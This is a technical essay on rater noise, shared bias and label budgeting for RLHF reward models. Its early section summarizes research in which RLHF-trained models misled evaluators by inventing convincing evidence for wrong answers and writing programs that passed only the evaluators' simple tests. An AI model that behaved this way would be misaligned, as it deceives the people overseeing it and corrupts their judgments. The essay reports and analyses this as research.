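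The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
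|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. A change of raters cannot explain this, because the researchers compared each evaluator's errors on outputs from before and after RLHF. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because evaluators used the full three minutes on questions for both sets of outputs. On programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the outputs produced after RLHF.

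A shrinking gap between two outputs can't explain it either, since evaluators judged one output at a time against a known answer. A lower β could explain the programming result, because noisier judgments would move the false positive rate from 30% toward 50%. But for questions the rate rose to 65% and 70%. Noise alone can't raise it above 50%, so something must have biased evaluators toward the wrong judgment. Some may have deferred to the model when they were unsure, which would also be a systematic error.

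The outputs suggest how this happened. After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

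When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so more training was not enough to cause the effect. The likely cause is a reward that shares the evaluators' weaknesses. This is especially plausible for programming, where the researchers imitated evaluators' checks by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

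The study is good evidence that a stage effect can occur, but not of how large the effect is in current chatbots. Its models had about 7 billion parameters, its evaluators worked under time pressure, and its questions were difficult enough that people were near chance even before RLHF.

### Why a shared error is bias

Variance measures how labels differ, so it does not include an error that every rater makes. A facet model includes such an error, for example a shared preference for long answers, in the output's estimated quality.

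In Wen and colleagues' figures for the general reward, the chance that a rater approves a wrong answer rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, under the simplifying assumptions that all wrong answers are equally convincing and that raters judge independently.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| One rater approves a wrong answer | 47% | 70% |
| Two raters agree about it | 50% | 58% |
| A majority of five raters approves it | 44% | 84% |

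Agreement rises while accuracy falls, so a developer who tracked only agreement would conclude that the labels had improved. Adding raters makes the result worse, because a majority vote removes the errors that differ between raters and leaves the one they share. Weighting labels by confidence might not help, because evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers with full confidence after RLHF.

The opposite mistake is to count a shared preference as noise. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's true reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy. An analyst who fitted β to the known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did, would treat those choices as random errors and report a low β, even though the volunteers largely agreed and may have noticed something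 the reward left out.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Showing raters early and late outputs in one session, which separates training stage from occasion, can also separate these explanations if raters don't know which outputs are which. Metz and colleagues designed RLHF-Blender to allow this by showing people recorded behaviour from agents of different skill levels. The session should include some early pairs that the same raters have labelled before.

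| Explanation | Early pairs, labelled again | Late pairs | A known mistake added to an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaps have shrunk | Same agreement as before | Lower agreement | Raters notice it equally often in early and late outputs |
| Raters have become noisier | Lower agreement | Lower agreement | Raters notice it less often in both |
| Late outputs are harder to judge | Same agreement as before | Lower agreement | Raters notice it less often in late outputs |
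| Raters share a new bias toward late outputs | Same agreement as before | Agreement can rise or fall | The result depends on the bias |

Suppose an experimenter adds the same factual error to copies of answers from early and late in training, and rewords the copies so that the error is not the only difference. The error should create a similar reward gap at both stages. If raters prefer the correct version 88% of the time for early answers and 62% for late ones, the log-odds have fallen from about 2 to 0.5. β itself would then have dropped to a quarter of its early value, provided that the error is equally bad in both answers. That may not hold if people forgive a mistake more readily in an otherwise excellent answer.

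Detecting a bias that raters share requires a standard other than their own labels. Developers can run a full set of tests on programs, and experts can check a sample of factual answers without a time limit. If raters prefer the wrong answer more than half the time, noise alone cannot explain it. Questions without a right answer cannot be checked this way, so a change in what raters prefer could be a bias or a reasonable response to better answers.

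## Whether disagreement between raters is error

Facet models can estimate how much raters' lasting tastes add to the variance in labels, but not whether a developer should remove that variance or learn from it. The argument for calling it error has three premises:

1. The target of reward learning is the average reward over a population.
2. The raters are a fair sample of that population.
3. A rater's departure from the average is no part of the target.

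If all three are true, differences in taste only make the estimate of the target less precise, and hiring more raters averages them out.

### The average as the target

The best argument for the first premise is that comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to all of one person's rewards, because it changes none of that person's choices. A rule for combining people's rewards should therefore not depend on these constants. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. With equal weights, the weighted sum is the average.

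Suppose Ana's rewards for answers X and Y are 4 and 2, and Ben's are 1 and 2. X has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. A rule that protects whoever is worse off picks Y, because the lowest reward is 2 for Y and 1 for X. If 5 is added to both of Ben's rewards, X's average is still higher by 0.5, but the protective rule now picks X, because the lowest reward is 4 for X and 2 for Y. Comparisons between answers can't show which version of Ben's rewards is right, so they don't provide enough information to apply the protective rule.

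This shows only that the alternatives need information that comparisons lack, not that the average is fair. The average can also weight raters unequally. If Ana and Ben care equally about an answer but Ana's β is twice Ben's, her fitted rewards are twice as far apart, so her opinion gets twice the weight. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone is equally noisy.

The first premise also assumes that everyone gets the same policy. That makes sense if the system cannot distinguish between users, or if a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

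Standard training will not produce the average, even for a developer who accepts the premise. When raters differ, direct preference optimization ranks outputs by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers an output to a random alternative. This chance depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. In their analysis of a Pew survey of 5,101 people about electric cars, changing the mix also changed which answer ranked first.

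### The raters as a sample

Adding raters reduces sampling error but does not correct skewed recruitment. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% favoured the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment, but in East Malaysia 65% favoured equal treatment. A company that recruited raters only in East Malaysia would find a clear majority for equal treatment, and recruiting more of them there would make it more confident in a wrong estimate of the national average.

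Matching the panel to the population's demographics may help less than expected. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. These figures are low partly because most of the variance comes from differences between prompts, but a panel with the same traits as the population can still judge harm differently.

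### The same variance on two prompts

The third premise depends on the universe of generalization, which is the set of raters and conditions that the developer wants the labels to represent. Suppose that on each of two prompts, 80% of raters always prefer one answer and 20% always prefer the other. One prompt asks who the South African president is, and the minority prefers "Jacob Zuma". The other asks "Is Kanye a good role model?", and the minority prefers an answer that takes a side, while the majority prefers a neutral one. Persistent disagreement, τ, is 0.64 for both prompts.

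If all users share one assistant, the universe is everyone, and this variance counts as error for both prompts. If the assistant serves one person, that person's lasting preferences are the universe score, and the same variance counts as signal. That is right for the Kanye prompt, where the assistant should learn which answer its user likes, but wrong for the factual prompt, because someone who asks for the president's name presumably wants the correct one. A better universe for the factual prompt is raters who know the answer, who would hardly disagree.

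Developers can't always tell which kind of prompt they have. Chua and colleagues use the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia formed only in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A developer who treated 1957 as the only right answer would count a well-informed rater from Sabah as mistaken. Chew and colleagues' comparison of item and annotator variances would not settle the matter, because it measures how people disagree, not whether they have good reasons.

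Chua and colleagues recruited 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot responses to 107 prompts on local issues, to find out how often several answers are acceptable. Three raters judged each prompt, accepting or rejecting each of its three responses. In 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had the approval of two or more raters. They argue that choosing a single winner discards the other acceptable responses.

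That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. Participants' written reasons, some of which appeal to local customs or practical needs, are better evidence that more than one answer was valid. A reward model can give two good responses equally high scores, so it does not have to rank one above the other.

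### Averaging the differences out

The case for averaging raters' labels is strongest when one assistant has to serve everyone. Averaging reduces the effects of both slips and unusual tastes, and it keeps the assistant from treating one person's false belief as true for that person. The average is also the natural target if nobody deserves more weight than anyone else.

The usual objection is that an average may suit nobody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The averaged reward is about the same for both responses, so the policy keeps whatever mix of styles it had before. The paper's claim that the averaged reward satisfies neither user is slightly too strong, because each user sometimes gets the preferred style.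 But neither gets it reliably, even though a few labels from each user could have revealed what they wanted.

### Modelling the differences

A split vote can mean that two answers are about equally good or that raters differ strongly over one of them. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap. Variance-aware reward models instead give each answer a mean reward *r* and a standard deviation *s*. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use this formula, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

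P(rater picks A) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Comparisons alone cannot determine *r* and *s*, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels per answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If answer A passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If answer B passes them 98% and 50% of the time, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is about 1. A developer could then choose B as the less divisive of two equally good answers.

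The method did better than the alternatives on four datasets where raters often disagree. However, Fang and colleagues made the threshold labels from the scores of reward models or AI judges, so those labels don't directly record how people differ. The estimated standard deviation probably mixes human disagreement with the reward model's uncertainty. It also combines differences in taste with carelessness, which only repeated labels can separate.

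Personalized reward models predict what each user would prefer. Li and colleagues found that personalization consistently improved predictions of people's harm ratings. Their data suit this approach well because each person rated 150 prompts.

For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer met a particular user's criteria and the other avoided them. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Reward models that the researchers had fine-tuned for personalization did so only 49% to 68% of the time.

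This is not strong evidence against personalization. The dataset has only one question per user, so methods that normally learn from several had little data. The general models were not given the users' histories in this test, so they must have succeeded by using criteria that many users share or differences in general quality. Human evaluators did give the rejected answers somewhat lower helpfulness scores.

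The case for modelling differences between raters is strongest when each person supplies many labels and the assistant can act on what it learns. With only a few labels per person, a model can treat a labelling error as a preference.

### Whether the rater has a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether a rater has a preference at all before averaging or modelling it. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly over time. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

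They divide labels into four kinds. To illustrate these kinds, they searched PRISM for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs and kept the 44 in which the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Recommended treatment | Cases |
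|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to a thank-you, scored 100 and 50 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A chatbot's agreement to stop discussing slavery, scored 90 and 59 | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution | 14 (32%) |
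| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference, though possibly unsettled | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training | 1 (2%) |

The percentages describe only labels that had changed by at least 15 points, so they do not show that 57% of PRISM's labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on which preferences the researchers could imagine. They counted all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible basis for a preference. If a rater's score changed because they had grown tired of stock greetings, that label would also be counted as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can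 produce the same scores.

They also consider whether the changes reflect inattention. They reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters judged clear cases sensibly but still changed their scores when the wording changed. This makes general carelessness less likely, but someone who passes an attention check can still misread a later prompt.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the response they had rejected, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

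Wu concludes that people construct preferences while answering, but they may have had a preference and forgotten which text it belonged to, because the explanation page did not show the two responses side by side. Some of their explanations described the response they had originally chosen. Asking them to compare the same pair again would be a more direct test. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this after three days, people repeated their choices more often than not.

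Labels from raters with no preference may do little harm. If half the raters pick X 80% of the time and the other half choose at random, X still wins 65% of comparisons, so the ranking is right and only its lead shrinks. The harm is greater when raters without a preference lean the same way, for example toward the first answer or the longer one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They object to treating absent preferences, or choices that follow wording and order, in the same way.

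Random labels may not be neutral either. When Wu swapped half the labels in a training set, which removed all information about preferences, the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The effect would be smaller in a dataset with only some random labels, because the model would still learn something about quality from the others.

### Variation within a theme

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in other ways. One measure used seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they judged equivalent, they counted a person's two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points. For the other four, the threshold was a difference of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Overall, 11.6% of 673 observations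 were inconsistent.

Some of these gaps may reflect how people in general read the prompts. The two requests about sabotaging a reactor, which the researchers judged equivalent, had average ratings of 80 and 65. This 15-point difference suggests that many raters found one version more alarming, which is an effect of the task rather than of inconsistency in individual raters.

Their other measure, the inconsistency ratio, is the basis of their main results. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes of harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated:

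inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Li and colleagues deliberately wrote the prompts within each theme to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give them different scores. In the terms of generalizability theory, the variance within a theme includes real differences between prompts as well as taste and noise. When a rater scores the same prompt more than once, neither prompt differences nor taste contributes to the variance, which then reflects only changes in the rater's answers.

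The inconsistency ratio partly measures whether people judge prompts by topic or by detail. Someone who gives every prompt about violence 90 and every prompt about privacy 30, without reading further, has a ratio of 0. Someone who reads each prompt closely and gives scores from 10 to 90 within both topics has a ratio of about 1, even if they would give the same scores the next day.

This would also explain why, in their model, the ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008). We would expect that difference if some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others.

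### Flipped harm labels and the 13-point gap

Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median inconsistency ratio. The half with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

Strict raters could also appear more consistent because the scale has an upper limit, even if they are no more likely than others to repeat their scores. A strict rater may give nearly every prompt in a dangerous theme a score close to 100, which leaves little room for variation within that theme. Harmless prompts in other themes keep the rater's overall variance high, so the ratio of within-theme to overall variance is low.

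The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift in average ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters, but 13.19 is the difference between the two halves' averages. If the halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by half that difference, about 6.6 points.

The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but the paper does not show the calculation. If the figure is that sum, filtering out the less consistent raters flips about 11% of labels.

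Some flips would happen even if the ratio measured nothing useful, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where any change of raters could easily change the majority label. Comparing the 17 flips with the number from random halves of the panel would show how many depend on the ratio.

These results show that the choice of raters can change harm labels, but not that the excluded raters lacked preferences or that the remaining labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

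### Reliable labels that measure the wrong thing

Reliability is how consistently labels distinguish outputs, while validity is whether they measure what the developer intended. A bias that every rater shares can raise reliability while lowering validity.

In the earlier example, the output variance is 0.40 and the relative error is 0.65. Suppose all of that output variance comes from differences in true quality. If every rater also favours longer answers, and this adds a variance of 0.30 unrelated to quality, the output component rises to 0.70.

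| | No shared bias | Shared bias toward length |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability coefficient of one label | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between one label and true quality | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between the average of all possible labels and true quality | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Averaging more labels cannot raise the last correlation above 0.76. Modelling differences between raters does not help either, because all the raters share the same bias. A variance-aware model would treat that bias as part of the mean reward, and a personalized model would learn it separately for every user.

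Checking for consistency has the same limit, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give the same answer every time and still measure something other than what the developer intended. If only some raters read the word that way, the difference is counted as rater taste, but if all of them do, the shared reading doesn't affect the variance components. Filtering for consistency could make a bias worse, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass every repeat test.

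## How to collect reward labels given the variance components

With money for four labels per output, a developer could ask four raters once each or one rater four times. A D-study compares such plans before anyone pays for the labels, by dividing each variance component by the number of conditions that the plan averages over. In the invented example for generalizability theory, outputs had a variance of 0.40. The relative error of one label came from rater taste (0.20), output-by-occasion effects (0.03) and the residual (0.42). With four raters on one occasion:

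Relative error = 0.20/4 + 0.03/1 + 0.42/4 = 0.185

Generalizability coefficient = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.185) = 0.68

With one rater on four occasions:

Relative error = 0.20/1 + 0.03/4 + 0.42/4 = 0.3125

Generalizability coefficient = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.3125) = 0.56

Both plans average slips over four labels, but only the first also averages over tastes.

| Plan | Labels per output | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
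| One rater, one occasion | 1 | 0.38 |
| One rater, four occasions | 4 | 0.56 |
| Two raters, the same two occasions | 4 | 0.65 |
| Four raters, one occasion | 4 | 0.68 |
| Four raters, a different occasion each | 4 | 0.71 |

Even unlimited repeats from one rater would only raise the coefficient to 0.67. Reaching 0.80 takes seven raters in separate sessions.

If each output had its own raters and sessions, severity would also count as error, and the coefficient would be 0.63 for four raters on one occasion and 0.48 for one rater on four occasions.

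Projections for AI raters follow the same pattern. In Kishore's simulated data, five runs of one model with one prompt wording raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Messing projected the standard error of the average score on the AILuminate safety benchmark. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges and three wordings would cut the error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as one judge and one wording, and would cut the error by only another 5%.

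### What to buy for each source of noise

In the invented example, adding raters is the best use of the labeling budget because raters' tastes differ widely and each new rater also helps average out slips. Other sources of noise require different remedies.

| Largest source of noise | Sign in the data | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Raters' average scores differ on the same outputs | Comparisons, or enough shared outputs to correct for severity |
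| Taste | Raters repeat their own choices but contradict one another | More raters |
| Slips | Raters contradict their own earlier choices | More labels from anyone, or a feedback type that makes mistakes easier to notice |
| Session effects | A rater's labels shift together from one session to the next | Labels spread over more sessions |
| Different readings of the task | Disagreement is concentrated on one criterion or kind of prompt | Clearer instructions |
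| Quality that the reward model cannot predict | Predictions stay poor even against averages of many labels | More prompts and outputs |

Differences in taste are hard to distinguish from different readings of the task, because both make raters consistent with themselves but not with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the results suggest that annotators had stable but different ideas of what "similar in meaning" meant. If so, a better definition might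 help more than repeated ratings. When raters understand the question but want different things, instructions are a poor remedy because they can hide the disagreement without resolving it.

A different feedback type can reduce slips. For example, translators marked shared errors more consistently after seeing two translations side by side. It can also widen the gap between the outputs in a pair. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies labels from raters who pick the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce and a smaller N when AI judges make labels cheap. The paper probably understates the rater's extra work. It estimates that finding the best candidate takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, a tournament has three rounds and seven comparisons.

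### Why one label per output is often best

A D-study measures how reliably the labels score the outputs in the dataset. The main objection to using one here is that a reward model has to score new outputs, so a developer may not need a precise score for any output in the training set.

Suppose each output gets *k* labels. Their average differs from the reward model's best possible prediction for two reasons. The output may be better or worse than anything the model can predict from its text, which adds a variance of *m*. The labels also contain errors, which add a variance of *e*/*k*. Both act as noise when the model is fitted. With *n* outputs, the uncertainty in what the model learns is roughly proportional to:

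(m + e/k) / n

If outputs are free and the budget is *N* labels, then *n* is *N*/*k*, and the expression becomes (*mk* + *e*) / *N*. This is smallest when *k* is 1, because a second label on the same output reduces only the label error, while a label on a new output helps average out both kinds of noise.

The answer can change when outputs cost money. If a new output costs *c* and a label costs *l*, a budget B pays for B / (c + kl) outputs, and the uncertainty is proportional to:

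(m + e/k) × (c + kl) / B

Two terms in this product depend on *k*. One is *mlk*, which grows with *k*, and the other is *ec*/*k*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

k = √(ec / (ml))

Suppose *e* is 0.65, the relative error in the invented example, and the reward model leaves 0.10 of the variance between outputs unexplained. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 for a human preference label. If a specialist charges $1 to write each new prompt, the best number of labels is √(0.65 × 1 / (0.10 × 0.67)), or about 3.1.

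| Labels per output | Outputs for $1,000 | Variance compared with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599 | 31% higher |
| 2 | 427 | 4% higher |
| 3 | 332 | – |
| 10 | 130 | 33% higher |

Two labels are nearly as good as three, so the developer doesn't need precise values of *m* and *e*.

Most chatbot outputs are much cheaper than this. In *Balancing the Budget*, having GPT-4o write an example answer cost $0.0023. At that price, the formula gives 0.15 labels per answer, so one human label is best. With an AI judge at $0.0011 per label, it gives about 3.7, because a label now costs less than an answer. Those labels should come from different judges, since repeated runs of one judge share the same biases.

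The derivation is exact only for simple linear models, so it is a rough guide for a neural reward model. For comparisons, the unit is a pair of outputs rather than a single output, and *m* and *e* describe differences between the two outputs in a pair.

### Tastes that recur across outputs

The formula treats errors on different outputs as independent. They are correlated if a rater prefers long answers, because that preference affects every label the rater gives. Labelling more outputs with the same raters then gives a more precise estimate of those raters' average preference, which may differ from the population's.

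Suppose a reward model learns how much weight to give to length, and raters' own weights have a variance of 0.25. With R raters and *n* outputs labelled once each, the variance of the learned weight is roughly:

0.25 / R + (m + e) / n

Here length is in standard deviations, and *m* + *e* is 0.75 as before. Five raters who label 10,000 outputs leave a variance of 0.050, nearly all of it from the first term. Fifty raters who label 1,000 outputs leave 0.006, about a ninth as much with a tenth of the labels.

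A developer should choose the number of raters separately from the number of labels per output. One label per output works well if the labels come from many people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators over about nine months, so any unusual tastes in that group could have had a lasting effect on the reward model.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared a crowd of annotators with a pool of experts. The two pools often disagreed about individual items but ranked six chatbot models in the same order. Jha warns that anything that uses labels item by item, as reward training does, is less safe than ranking a few models. But reward training also averages over items, so disagreements that follow no pattern would largely cancel. A preference shared within one pool, such as for longer answers, would not.

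Adding raters helps only if they are reasonably careful. *REALM* (2026) simulated one reliable annotator alongside a growing number who answered almost at random, and performance under ordinary training fell toward chance. A method that estimated each annotator's reliability did better at every pool size. It had more trouble identifying the reliable annotator on a task with only two possible answers, and comparisons between two responses have the same limitation.

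### Experiments with one label and several

Much of the evidence on whether to collect one label or several per item comes from classifiers, not reward models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect single labels on more items. Suppose each label is right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, which makes the expected difference between the classifiers' scores 1.42 times as large. Using the same number of labels on three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is a bigger gain. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets and found the same answer. The theorem can fail when unlabelled items are expensive, which is consistent with the formula for *k*.

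Picking the better classifier is like choosing between two finished reward models, but training a reward model is a different problem, and Dorner and Hardt describe mixed results for training. Collecting several labels per item worked better for some decision trees in a 2008 study when labels were very noisy, but a 2021 study found that single labels were better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise, a setting closer to reward modelling.

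The number of labels to collect per item also depends on what the model needs to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on language inference items that had 100 labels each. Training on the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label hardly changed accuracy (77.8% against 76.9%), but it raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Ten labels per item were enough for most of the improvement in predicted label proportions, while identifying the items people disagree on took 20 to 50. The number of items stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test whether labeling new items would have helped more.

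Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, varied both the number of items and the number of raters per item. On every dataset, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough, on at least one metric, to compare models reliably while accounting for human disagreement. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. This is compatible with Dorner and Hardt's result, which assumes that the majority's answer is the target. Their setting is closer to that of a developer who wants an ordinary reward model, but a developer who wants to model how much people differ is better guided by *Forest vs Tree*.

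When an output has several labels, the developer can take a majority vote or train on every label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, show that using all the labels is more efficient if the model of how people label is right, or can be learned. Under a Bradley–Terry model, for example, a three-to-one vote gives information about the size of the reward gap, and keeping only the majority label discards that information. Majority votes are more robust if the model is wrong.

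Outputs don't all need the same number of labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated labellers of known accuracy and stopped labelling each image once the answer was certain enough. With this rule, the same budget covered about 23% to 50% more images. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests giving more annotators to items that are likely to divide people, but its predictions of disagreement were only moderately accurate and tended to be too low for the most divisive items.

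A similar choice arises between fewer accurate labels and more labels that are cheaper but less accurate. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), accurate labels cost $1 and weak ones cost $0.10. The best plan used only weak labels for budgets up to $64, a mixture between $256 and about $1,000, and only accurate labels above that. A large budget can buy enough accurate labels without weak ones, and collecting more weak labels does not average out the errors they share.

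MultiPref would allow a more direct test for reward models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset has four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, from 227 annotators. A researcher could train one reward model on about 10,000 pairs with one label each and another on 2,500 pairs with four labels each. Using the same annotators for both would keep the number of raters from affecting the result.

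### A large set and a small linked set

Single labels, one per pair, work well for training, but they don't reveal how much of the noise comes from differences in raters' taste. A mixed design keeps most of their benefit and also measures the noise. Each pair in a large set gets one label, and raters also judge a small shared set more than once and in more than one form.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used part of this design. It collected one label for each of 3,800 items and labels from three annotators for each of another 950, rotating through all 20 possible trios of six annotators. Repeated labels from the same annotator are much less common. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a review of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, which found that only 56 reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

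The table gives one possible plan for 10,000 labels from 40 raters.

| Part | Labels per rater | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs, compared once | 190 | 7,600 | Training the reward model |
| 80 shared pairs, each compared by ten raters | 20 | 800 | Linking raters and measuring disagreement between them |
| The same comparisons by the same raters, weeks later | 20 | 800 | Separating taste from noise |
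| Separate ratings of outputs from ten of those pairs | 20 | 800 | Comparing feedback types and estimating severity |

The linked pairs should be a random sample of all the pairs. If they were unusually difficult, the developer would overestimate the noise in the large set. Random selection may have little disadvantage in the large set too. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), methods that chose the most informative comparisons did no better than random selection when the labels came from a crowd.

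Half of the repeats should swap the order of the outputs to reveal position bias. The large set gives a better estimate of the average bias, provided the order there is random. With a reward gap of 1 and a position bias of 0.5, raters would pick the first output about 60% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from 50% over thousands of pairs.

The linked set uses 24% of the budget. Even if its labels were useless for training the reward model, the standard errors of the model's estimates would rise by only about 15%. The linked set lets the developer estimate how often raters repeat their choices, with a standard error of about two percentage points, or somewhat more if inconsistency is concentrated in a few raters or pairs. A company that keeps the same panel and kind of task could use a smaller linked set next time. The cost is harder to justify for a single small dataset that will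 never be extended.

The design's 40 raters are too few to represent many different groups of users, and its 80 pairs are too few to give separate estimates for a dozen kinds of task. A developer who expects noise to vary between tasks should use more shared pairs and have fewer raters label each one.

### Memory and practice

When raters remember their first answers, an analyst can mistake noise for lasting differences in their preferences. In population A, described earlier, every rater picks X with probability 0.75, so raters matched their own earlier choices and one another's equally often, 62.5% of the time. If they copy 30% of their answers from memory, they repeat 74% of their choices, and an analyst would wrongly estimate a persistent disagreement (τ) of about 0.23.

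A longer gap between sessions reduces this problem, but it gives raters time to change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after their main annotation work to measure how their competence developed. A changed label in such a study may be an improvement rather than a slip. A developer can limit this effect by starting the linked set only after raters have practised.

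It also helps to repeat some pairs after a short gap, such as one week, and different pairs after a longer one, such as four weeks. If raters repeat fewer choices after the longer gap, they have either forgotten their answers or changed their standards. The developer could then ask raters which pairs they recognize, and check whether the difference remains among the pairs they don't. Mixing the repeats with new pairs makes the repeats harder to spot.

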